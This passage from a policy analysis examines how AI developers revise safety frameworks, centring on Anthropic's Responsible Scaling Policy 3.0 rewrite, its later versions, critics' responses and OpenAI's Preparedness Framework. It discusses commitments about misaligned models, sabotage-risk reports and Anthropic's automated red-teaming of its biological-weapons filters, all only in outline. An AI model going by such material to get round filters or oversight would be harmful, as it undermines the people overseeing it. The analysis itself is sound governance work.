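| What the developer gives up | What it adds | Can reviewers compare them? |
|---|---|---|
| A filter against biological misuse | A different filter for the same users | Yes, by testing both against the same attempts |
| A deadline for fixing security flaws | A shorter deadline for the same flaws and a longer one for others | Partly, if records show how often each kind of flaw leads to an attack |
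| One safeguard against ransomware | Another safeguard against ransomware | Often only which is better, not by how much |
| A safeguard against cyberattacks | A safeguard against biological weapons | No, because the harms and the evidence differ too much |
| Testing before internal use | Public reports | No, unless the reports trigger a specific action |
| Board approval for risky decisions | More safety research | No, because nobody can calculate what either prevents |

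A filter that blocks 97 percent of test attempts is better than one that blocks 95 percent only if those attempts resemble real ones and the developer runs both filters on the same conversations. Reviewers can check both conditions without estimating how likely a biological attack is.

Comparing cyberattacks with biological weapons requires an exchange rate between money and lives. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 covers risks of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. These are separate thresholds, so the $20 million per death found by dividing them is not a price at which developers may trade one harm for the other. Even with an agreed price, someone would still have to estimate how likely each attack is.

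Risks from losing control of AI are harder still to measure, because there are no past catastrophes to learn from. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover these risks but have tested it mostly on cyberattacks. They don't claim it works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. Commitments about who makes decisions may be the hardest to measure. Even for nuclear plants, the NRC says analysts cannot explicitly assess how an organisation's performance affects risk.

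Supporters of netting could reply that boards have to compare gains and losses anyway. A board that approves a mixed revision has decided, at least implicitly, that the new framework is acceptable despite what it loses. A rough estimate with stated assumptions may be a better basis for that judgment than an unexplained impression.

This is a good argument for using estimates in the evaluation. Reviewers can ask how the answer changes if the shutdown works 60 percent of the time, who would bear the additional risk, and what the lost test used to reveal. They may still approve a revision whose gains and losses they can't measure in the same unit, but they should explain why the loss is acceptable without claiming that the gain cancels it out.

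## A real case: Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its safety framework with version 3.0, a complete rewrite. The company gave up several promises about how it would handle more dangerous models and took on new duties to report on risk. It said it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, concluded that the additions "help compensate for the changes". Other informed readers judged the same changes much more harshly.

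### What Anthropic gave up

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), safeguards came in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the default, and a model that reached a capability threshold needed a higher tier. ASL-3 added defences against persistent misuse and against most attackers who might try to steal a model's weights, the files that make up the trained model. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

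Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains that commitment. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards (hard, with an exception) | Delays in two situations that depend on competitors (hard in form) |
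| Future safeguard tiers | ASL-4 for more dangerous models, with details to follow (partly hard) | No future tiers; developers should make a strong argument for safety (soft) |
| Protection against theft by states | Mandatory for models that dramatically speed up AI progress (hard) | A recommendation for the industry (soft) |
| Written case that risks from misaligned models are acceptable | Mandatory once a model can replace an entry-level researcher (hard) | A recommendation to make a similar argument at a higher threshold (soft) |
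| Inconclusive tests | Anthropic acts as though the model has passed the threshold (hard) | No such rule |
| Full capability tests | After six months of improvements or a large jump in performance (hard) | No schedule, but Risk Reports include test results |
| Notice to the US government | When a model needs more than ASL-2 (hard) | No such promise |

Anthropic dropped its promise to write what it called an affirmative case shortly before the promise was likely to apply. The case would have had to identify the most pressing risks from models that pursue goals nobody intended, and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold for requiring one, but it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Anthropic was already doing much of the work, however,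 because it had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its decision about the threshold.

The rule on inconclusive tests mattered for the same reason. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below a threshold, whereas in version 3.0 the threshold for automated research applies once Anthropic determines that a model has reached it. When tests are inconclusive, the company therefore no longer has to assume that the model has reached the threshold.

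The change to testing resembles the invented revision. Anthropic may well test its models as often as before, but it no longer promises to test them on a fixed schedule.

The rewrite also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks and removed a promise to keep studying cyberattacks. Anthropic gave no reason. GovAI suggests that the company may have come to think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That is harder to believe of cyberattacks now than in February, because six months later OpenAI placed a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

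### How firm the promise to pause was

Version 2.2 contained one precise rule on pausing. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic didn't have it in place, the company would pause training any model at least as capable. By February 2026 Anthropic had ASL-3 security, so this rule had served its purpose. The general promise still covered later tiers, but Anthropic had never written a pausing procedure for ASL-4 or defined ASL-4 in any detail.

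The first version of the policy, from 2023, also had an escape clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version widened this clause, which was in a footnote by version 2.2. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

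GovAI is right that this escape clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, but a promise with an exception still binds when the exception doesn't apply. In version 3.0, Anthropic describes a world in which careful developers pause while careless ones go ahead, and adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". So Anthropic gave up the promise before it had grounds to use the escape clause.

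The rewrite also reversed the default. As GovAI explains, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Suppose Anthropic is about to build a model that could automate AI research, and it can't tell whether a rival is three months or two years behind. Under the old policy, it would have needed its safeguards in place first unless it could point to a careless rival. Under version 3.0, it must delay only if it has "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon have such a model, so this uncertainty lets it go ahead.

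A screener should therefore treat the old promise as a hard commitment with a real exception. The promise was weaker than many people believed, but Anthropic could not have used the exception quietly.

### What it kept and what it added

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain measures at least as robust over time. This commitment is arguably firmer than the old one, because the previous policy's escape clause would have let the company lower those protections. Anthropic did not always apply the protections fully under either version. Its filters for biological weapons content were off for contractors' chats until April 2026.

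| Addition in version 3.0 | Hard or soft |
|---|---|
| A Risk Report every three to six months | Hard |
| A published analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model adds significant risk | Hard, but Anthropic makes the finding |
| A Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals | Hard duty to keep one; the goals are soft |
| External review of Risk Reports | Soft, with a narrow hard minimum |
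| Matching a competitor's better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Soft: a "significant effort", without necessarily delaying a model |
| Approval by the board and the trust when the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' risks | Hard, but Anthropic decides when it applies |
| Unredacted Risk Reports for all staff with regular clearance | Hard |

The hard additions mostly concern what Anthropic writes, who reads it and who approves it. Only the two promises to delay would hold back a model. One applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead, as in the example above. The other applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then have to match their overall level of protection before going ahead. This duty would not apply if even one of those competitors couldn't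 make that case.

When external review takes place, the terms are good. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, it sees everything except what the law or Anthropic's legal rights require the company to withhold, and it may publish criticism of the company. However, external review is compulsory only for heavily redacted reports on models that can automate AI research.

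### The case for the rewrite

Anthropic mainly argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others trained and released models with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He never saw a voluntary pause as a main goal. He wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to create agreement about the risks.

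Karnofsky thinks the first goal worked when the target was clear and within reach. To meet ASL-3, teams across Anthropic had to cooperate on making its models harder to trick into helping with weapons, and he doubts they would have got as far without the policy. ASL-4, by contrast, would probably have meant protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought a model might need this within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to do it in that time without a pause that might last years. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements, and the policy did little to help them choose.

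A promise to pause can also distort a company's judgment about risk. If Anthropic must pause when it announces that a model has reached a threshold, it has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't. GovAI counts this among the company's main justifications for the rewrite. The worry is plausible because the decision about Opus 4.6 had come to depend on Anthropic's subjective assessments, and Anthropic had a great deal to lose from concluding that the model had reached the threshold.

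Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone else. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of helping novices build weapons was low. Nine months later, it still lacked convincing evidence that the risk was high. Other companies and governments might ignore a developer that paused without such evidence, and then take its next warning less seriously.

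He wants people to judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that a weaker commitment is a worse one. Supporters of strict screening can accept most of this, since flagging a weakened commitment only leads to a review of the revision's merits.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite and became more positive as they studied it. They considered three courses open to Anthropic:

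1. It could keep the promise and actually pause, which in its view would cost it its place at the frontier.
2. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk.
3. It could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures.

They preferred the third because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. They also value the new information about models that Anthropic uses only internally, and note that no other leading developer gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

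Their objection to the second course also applies to the third. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may still justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk from others, so the temptation remains. Requiring the board and the trust to approve such an argument is an improvement, but Anthropic could have added that requirement to the old escape clause without dropping the promise.

The argument about the Roadmap is better. Anthropic had promised to meet ASL-4 standards that it hadn't defined, whereas the Roadmap sets concrete goals with dates. A soft goal that people are working towards can reduce risk more than a hard promise that hasn't been defined. This is a problem for any rule that gives soft commitments no credit, but it is a better reason to count the Roadmap in the evaluation than to skip the evaluation.

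### The case against it

Few critics wanted Anthropic to keep its promise merely because it had made it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not do what it had said. But he thinks it broke promises that people had relied on, which will make it harder for governments and other developers to trust Anthropic or each other. In his view, even when a company is right to break a promise, doing so can have bad consequences that the company should bear.

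He also disputes that the change was a small step from the old escape clause. Previously, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if somebody else reached a dangerous threshold first, but now it is willing to be the first to reach it. He expects the company to go ahead with almost any model unless the danger is obvious, and to justify doing so by pointing to competitors.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the company behind the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it. His complaint is that Anthropic benefited from the policy before rewriting it, because employees' assurances about it made working there more acceptable. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them and that they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

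Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once told a critic in writing that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and quoted the policy's statement that the company would "commit to pause". Since the rewrite, Hubinger has said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Mowshowitz quotes the exchange and argues that a reader would naturally have taken Hubinger's words as a firm promise.

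Ruben Bloom, another critic, sees the rewrite as part of a pattern. In 2022, Anthropic employees reassured him that the company wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities. When that stopped being true, they pointed to the safety policy instead, and now the policy has changed too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

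Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, and was trying to work out which firm commitments had the most leverage. He thinks the new commitments still matter because outsiders can verify more of them. Habryka answered that a company can't learn which firm commitments have the most leverage by making some and then replacing them, because commitments made only as experiments aren't firm.

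Risk Reports can make up for a lost promise only if people expect Anthropic to keep publishing them. Anyone who compares the old and new commitments at face value assumes that the new ones are as reliable as the old ones seemed, and the revision is evidence against that. GovAI accepts part of this criticism. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise was binding and failed to correct that impression, and that rebuilding trust will depend on whether the company follows the new policy.

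They also think the company could have committed to minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. These additions would have been a small burden and much firmer than the goals.

### What happened to the offsets

Anthropic had updated the new policy four times by July 2026, so readers can see whether the additions became stronger or weaker after the company received credit for them.

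| Version | Main changes | Effect on the offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Clearer threshold for automated research; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause | Little change |
| 3.2 (29 April) | The trust can request external reviews, approves the reviewers and receives regular briefings | Harder |
| 3.3 (26 May) | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons; revised rules for reports on single models | Mixed |
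| 3.4 (8 July) | Narrower threshold for automated research; fewer staff see unredacted reports; Anthropic discloses redactions | Mostly softer |

Version 3.2 is the clearest improvement. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the trust about reviewers, and the main trigger for a compulsory review depended on the company's own finding about a model. But a review that the trust requests may be private, so the public won't necessarily learn the result.

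The threshold for automated research helps determine when an external review is compulsory. In version 3.0, Anthropic set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic had quantified this in version 2.2 using effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms and other improvements. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one would mean growth of 35 × 35, or very roughly 1,000-fold.

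Readers found the new wording ambiguous because it could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, which wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that it meant the overall rate of progress. The company would consider the threshold met if progress was twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI and this could plausibly lead to further acceleration. Models that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

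Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace, but help from AI models restores it. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without them, so the threshold in version 3.1 could apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, so its threshold would not apply. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace is more likely to stay steady than to accelerate. That may be right, but fewer models would trigger a compulsory review as a result of the change.

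The new weapons threshold is harder to classify. Version 3.0 covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams build weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace specialists who number perhaps a few hundred worldwide. Anthropic lowered the required destructiveness but raised the required capability, so a screener couldn't tell from the text alone which models the change would add or remove.

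The promise on staff access shows how an offsetting improvement can later be reduced. Under version 2.2, most staff received summaries of safety reports. Version 3.0 promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance. Less than five months later, version 3.4 limited the full text to fewer staff, because Anthropic thought some information had become too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. The rest get a minimally redacted version, which is still more than they saw under version 2.2. But anyone who had counted full access as compensation for the lost promise to pause would need to reconsider whether the reduced access is enough, and the policy doesn't require that reassessment.

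Anthropic made another small cut without drawing much attention to it. In version 3.0, it promised that separate internal reviewers would examine each Risk Report, but by version 3.4 it promised only to seek comprehensive internal feedback.

Anthropic has kept up the reports, publishing them in February and August. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the policy changed since the previous report, which makes a series of small losses easier to notice. Some of the soft goals have also led to results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October the company completed a goal on testing its own safeguards, almost three months early.

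### The threshold arrives

The promises about future models began to matter in practice in November 2026. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared in a stock market filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on its overall progress and on the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold.

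Under version 2.2, a projected doubling of the pace was enough. The two definitions differ, but a similar finding would probably have required protection against theft by states. Without it, Anthropic would have had to pause or publicly use its escape clause. Under version 3.4, the main hard consequence is external review, which applies only to a redacted report on a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic's finding didn't say that any current model had crossed the threshold, so the review requirement may not apply yet.

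Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 30 November 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's.

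Karnofsky's side can reasonably cite this as evidence that a company doesn't need a binding promise to act cautiously. It also fits Mowshowitz's comment in April that he had more hope for a developer taking a stand in the present than for one promising to take it later. He said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at real cost. A pause in general release doesn't yet meet that condition, because it doesn't by itself stop training or internal use, and Anthropic can end it at any time since no commitment requires it.

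### Three verdicts on version 3.0

A strict screener would have flagged the rewrite quickly, even if the promise to pause was less firm than it looked. The affirmative case, the rule on inconclusive tests and the notice to the government were also hard commitments, and the escape clause didn't obviously cover the last two. The reviewers would then have had a list of losses to examine.

Such a list is useful because even careful readers can easily leave out some of the losses when they judge the overall balance. GovAI's account of the changes is detailed and fair, but it omits the rule on inconclusive tests, the testing schedule and the notice to the government.

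Netting the revision's improvements against its weakened commitments doesn't give a clear answer. Williams and Freund would probably have approved the revision in the end, but not on their first reading. They also wrote that its net effect would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted, which no one could have known in February. Mowshowitz read the same documents and thought the experiment in self-restraint was over. GovAI reached its more favourable view by, in effect, evaluating the revision, so its conclusion doesn't support skipping an evaluation.

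The answer also depends on the kind of netting. If the new framework only had to be protective enough, it might have passed easily, since the existing safeguards stayed in place and Karnofsky didn't think current models posed a high risk of catastrophe. If it had to be as protective as the old one, the reviewer would have had to put a value on a pause that might never happen.

A screener who required offsets to meet conditions would have compared each loss with the addition closest to it.

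| Loss | Closest addition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to pause | Risk Reports | A report can't stop a model |
| Promise to pause | Delays that depend on competitors | They cover far fewer situations |
| Protection against theft by states | Security goals in the Roadmap | The goals are soft and concern future work |
| Affirmative case on misaligned models | Risk Reports | Anthropic need not show that the risk is acceptable |
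| Testing schedule | Test results in Risk Reports | A report need not come before further training |

The affirmative case has the closest offsetting improvement, which is the Risk Reports. They deal with the same hazard, are a hard commitment, were available from the start, and also cover models below the old threshold. But in the affirmative case Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, whereas in a Risk Report it can describe a high risk and argue that the benefits justify it. A lenient screener might accept the exchange, and a cautious one would leave the decision to the evaluation.

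Both strict screening and screening with conditions would have sent the revision to evaluation, because nothing Anthropic added serves the same purpose as the promise to pause. The two differ here only in how many losses the reviewers would have to examine, and for a rewrite of this size, the conditions save little work.

An evaluation might well have approved version 3.0. Reviewers could have accepted that Anthropic couldn't realistically meet ASL-4 on time and still asked it to keep the rule on inconclusive tests, which doesn't depend on what competitors do. They could also have asked that the trust's power over external reviews start in February instead of April, and for the board approval that GovAI suggested. The board had to approve the rewrite anyway, but the policy didn't require it to examine each loss or explain publicly why it was acceptable.

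### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI offered less in return for what it removed from its Preparedness Framework. It said it would handle persuasion through other policies, which at least address the same hazard, but they are a good substitute only if one of them would hold back a model that had become too persuasive. The revision's other improvements did not address persuasion or the lower priority given to safety drills.

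However, OpenAI gave up less of its commitment to pause than Anthropic later did. It kept its rule on halting development of a Critical model, and its exception for competitors doesn't let OpenAI add meaningfully to the overall risk or drop to a rival's level of protection. Anthropic's old escape clause had neither condition, but Anthropic could have added both and kept its promise to pause.

OpenAI's current rewrite is a more serious test because any change to the rule on halting development would affect Astra, which is already at the Critical level. If OpenAI loosens that rule and offers better monitoring or more reporting in exchange, reviewers should ask whether those measures could stop a model at that level in time.

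## Whether netting lets firm commitments be exchanged for weak ones

A hard commitment barely constrains a developer while the situation it covers is years away, but once that situation arrives, the developer may have to delay a model. OpenAI wrote most of its framework in 2023, when its highest thresholds were hypothetical, and announced a rewrite in August 2026 as Astra approached one of them. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to revise a hard commitment just before it would constrain them, and netting can make that easy.

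### How the exchange works

Suppose a developer has promised to pause training if its security falls below a certain standard. It can exchange this promise for a weaker one in four steps:

1. The developer's next model is about to trigger the promise, and a pause would be expensive.
2. The developer drops the promise and adds a soft commitment, such as a goal to work towards better security, which is cheap to make.
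3. The screener counts both commitments at face value, meaning what each would be worth if the developer kept it. They look equal, so the revision passes.
4. The new text becomes the baseline for the next revision, and the next screener never sees the old promise.

Managers who face a damaging pause may conclude in good faith that the promise was a mistake, and they may be right. But people look hardest for flaws in a promise when keeping it will soon require a sacrifice.

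In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that came with them. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor and offered nothing in exchange, so this is an example of weakening a commitment around the time it takes effect, not of netting.

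OpenAI's framework illustrates the moving baseline. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said before April 2025 that it would not release any model above "medium risk". It then replaced this limit with a rule that lets it release high-risk models with appropriate safeguards. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds. Still, someone who compares the next version of the framework only with the April 2025 version won't know that the limit existed.

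### Three exchanges in a row

A developer has three hard commitments, each worth 10 units of protection, and is certain to keep them. In each revision, it replaces one with a soft commitment that would also be worth 10 units if kept, but it has only a 60 percent chance of keeping it. Each soft commitment therefore has an expected value of 6 units (10 × 0.6).

| | Hard commitments | Soft commitments | Face value | Expected value |
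|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original framework | 3 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| After the first revision | 2 | 1 | 30 | 26 |
| After the second | 1 | 2 | 30 | 22 |
| After the third | 0 | 3 | 30 | 18 |

A screener who nets at face value passes all three revisions, although the framework loses 40 percent of its expected value.

The expected value also doesn't show the greater risk of losing everything. If the developer's chances of keeping the three soft commitments are independent, it misses all of them about 6 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If one cause, such as pressure to catch up with a rival, would make it miss all three, it misses them all 40 percent of the time. The expected value is 18 in both cases.

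### When the exchange is an improvement

Supporters of netting can answer with the same arithmetic. If the developer had only a 50 percent chance of keeping each hard commitment, the original framework was worth 15 units. Each swap replaces 5 units with 6, so the total rises to 16, then 17, then 18. Both versions of the example end with the same framework and differ only in how much the original commitments were worth.

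If a firm commitment and a weak one would be equally valuable when kept, replacing the firm one with the weak one is an improvement whenever the developer is more likely to keep the weak one. Some informed readers thought this was true of Anthropic's promise to pause. Williams and Freund were less worried than others about losing that promise, partly because they already thought a pause was unlikely.

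However, a hard commitment can be useful even if people doubt it, because the developer knows that a breach would be visible. GovAI points out that the promise to pause raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, because that would have brought public scrutiny and possibly regulation. An actual pause would also have credibly signaled that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. GovAI expects much less reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits an unacceptable risk and justifies going ahead.

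Suppose a visible breach is worth 2 units because it prompts regulators and customers to act. A hard commitment with a 50 percent chance of being kept is worth 6 (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2), the same as the soft one, so the swap gains nothing. But if a developer that misses its security goal still does enough work to provide 3 units of protection, the soft commitment is worth 7.2 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3).

The supporters' arithmetic has a deeper problem, because the chance that a developer keeps a hard commitment depends partly on the screening rule. A developer can break a commitment or delete it before it applies. Suppose a developer never breaks a commitment that is in force but has an even chance of deleting it first. If the commitment is worth 10 units when kept, its expected value is 5, and swapping it for a soft one worth 6 looks like a gain. If stricter screening cut the chance of deletion to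 30 percent, the expected value would rise to 7, and the same swap would be a loss. Supporters who justify netting by how often developers abandon their promises may therefore be citing a rate that lenient review helped to produce.

### How often AI developers keep their promises

The broadest evidence concerns promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments. They divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

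The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The average is close to the 60 percent in the invented example, but it measures published evidence of compliance. A company scored zero on a question if the researchers found no such evidence, even if it was doing the work privately. Companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and they have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so the scores probably understate how far they kept their word.

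Most of the White House commitments were also soft. Companies agreed, for example, to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The commitments didn't specify what would count as success, so the researchers had to write their own criteria, and they recommend that future commitments include them. Their study provides little evidence on whether companies keep hard commitments more often, but it does suggest that applying a single discount to every developer would be badly wrong for some.

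For hard commitments, the evidence comes from individual cases. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and found the three-day delay in testing and three other lapses. It had updated some tests without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required it to update both. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one area weren't explicitly designed to provide the safety buffer the policy mentioned. Anthropic was assessing itself, and it judged that none of the lapses posed more than minimal risk. If that's right, it came close to keeping its hard commitments.

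OpenAI's rule on halting development had a harder test. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and let other work continue. It had also stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

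Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. The framework required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI never halted all work on Astra. But it didn't officially classify Astra as Critical until 1 September, when it also announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. So OpenAI never said it had a Critical model without adequate safeguards. The company controlled both decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have halted development under the rule if the safeguards had taken another six months.

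The pause still burdened OpenAI, which reported expensive delays to its research and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The rule may not fully explain the pause, since the break-in gave OpenAI a separate reason to slow down. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused.

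Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, four days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI's hard commitment may not explain why it paused when Anthropic did not, because the companies had different models and different incidents to deal with. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models in November, though no promise required it to.

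In these cases, developers missed hard commitments narrowly or interpreted them generously, but didn't openly defy them. The larger losses came from revisions. Anthropic, for instance, removed its promise to write an affirmative case on misaligned models before it had to fulfil it. If this pattern is typical, the chance that a hard commitment survives revision matters more than the chance that a developer breaks it, and a screening rule can influence whether it survives.

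### The record of Anthropic's Roadmap

Anthropic introduced its Frontier Safety Roadmap with version 3.0 of its policy. The roadmap is the best available record of how a developer treats soft commitments it offered partly as compensation. Anthropic (2026) logs every change to the roadmap's goals, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the old wording. By 19 October 2026, seven goals had reached a result.

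| Goal | First target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Reported complete on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March |
| List the components, costs and timeline of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
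| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Declared complete |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly met |
| Find weaknesses in its filters better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |

Anthropic met five of the seven goals (71 percent) on time or within about a week. That is somewhat better than the invented 60 percent, but seven goals are too few to estimate a rate, and the company judged its own success.

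Anthropic's goal for testing its filters produced the most impressive result. The company had been paying outsiders to find ways around the filters that block help with biological weapons. It built an automated system to do the same job and compared the two on eight questions for each of three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders took weeks or months. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of meeting this goal, so a soft commitment can evidently lead to difficult and useful work.

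The other successes were mostly easier. Anthropic said it was highly confident about the first two, which required it to start projects and write a report. The report was supposed to lead to new goals, although the company could instead announce that it would set none. In May it announced that it would set none, explaining that it was already starting a major project on data and that a public deadline wouldn't help.

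When Anthropic postponed the goal, it exchanged one soft commitment for another. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date back by four and a half months so that staff could work on a broader security goal due in July 2027. It thought this would do more for safety, and that may be true, but it gave up a near deadline for effort towards a distant one. When it later declared the work broadly complete, it acknowledged that it had not focused on matching physical security.

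Claude's Constitution describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic changed its goal based on the document twice. In February, it planned to update the public version within 90 days of relevant internal changes. From July, the 90 days began only when it deployed a model trained on the new text. In October, it retired the whole goal but kept the plan to update the document. By then, Anthropic had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended, and had stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed.

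Stopping a check that finds nothing can be a sensible use of staff, and one advantage of a soft goal is that it lets a company do this without a dispute. But the same freedom makes a soft goal a poor replacement for a promise that outsiders were relying on, because they have to take the company's word that the check was unnecessary.

Some of the most relevant goals are unfinished. Anthropic expected to have finished most of the Roadmap by the time its models could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. In November, the company declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. Three weeks earlier, it was still working on automated investigations of attacks and comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development, both due on 1 January 2027. Anthropic based the declaration partly on models it expected to build, so it may still finish these goals in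 time.

The record is reasonable evidence that Anthropic will meet most of its short-term goals. It is much weaker evidence about goals that would force the company to delay a profitable model, because none of the seven goals did.

### Whether other developers followed

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The concern was reasonable because many of those companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Mowshowitz described the same reaction among critics, who asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

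No clear case has emerged among Anthropic's two largest rivals. Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026, less than two months after the rewrite, and the main changes made it stricter. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company began tracking some risks earlier and raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

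OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention Anthropic's policy. The company said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its current framework, and the measures it described were additions. The final text could still loosen the rule on halting development. If it does, Anthropic's example may have made that decision easier without OpenAI citing it as a reason.

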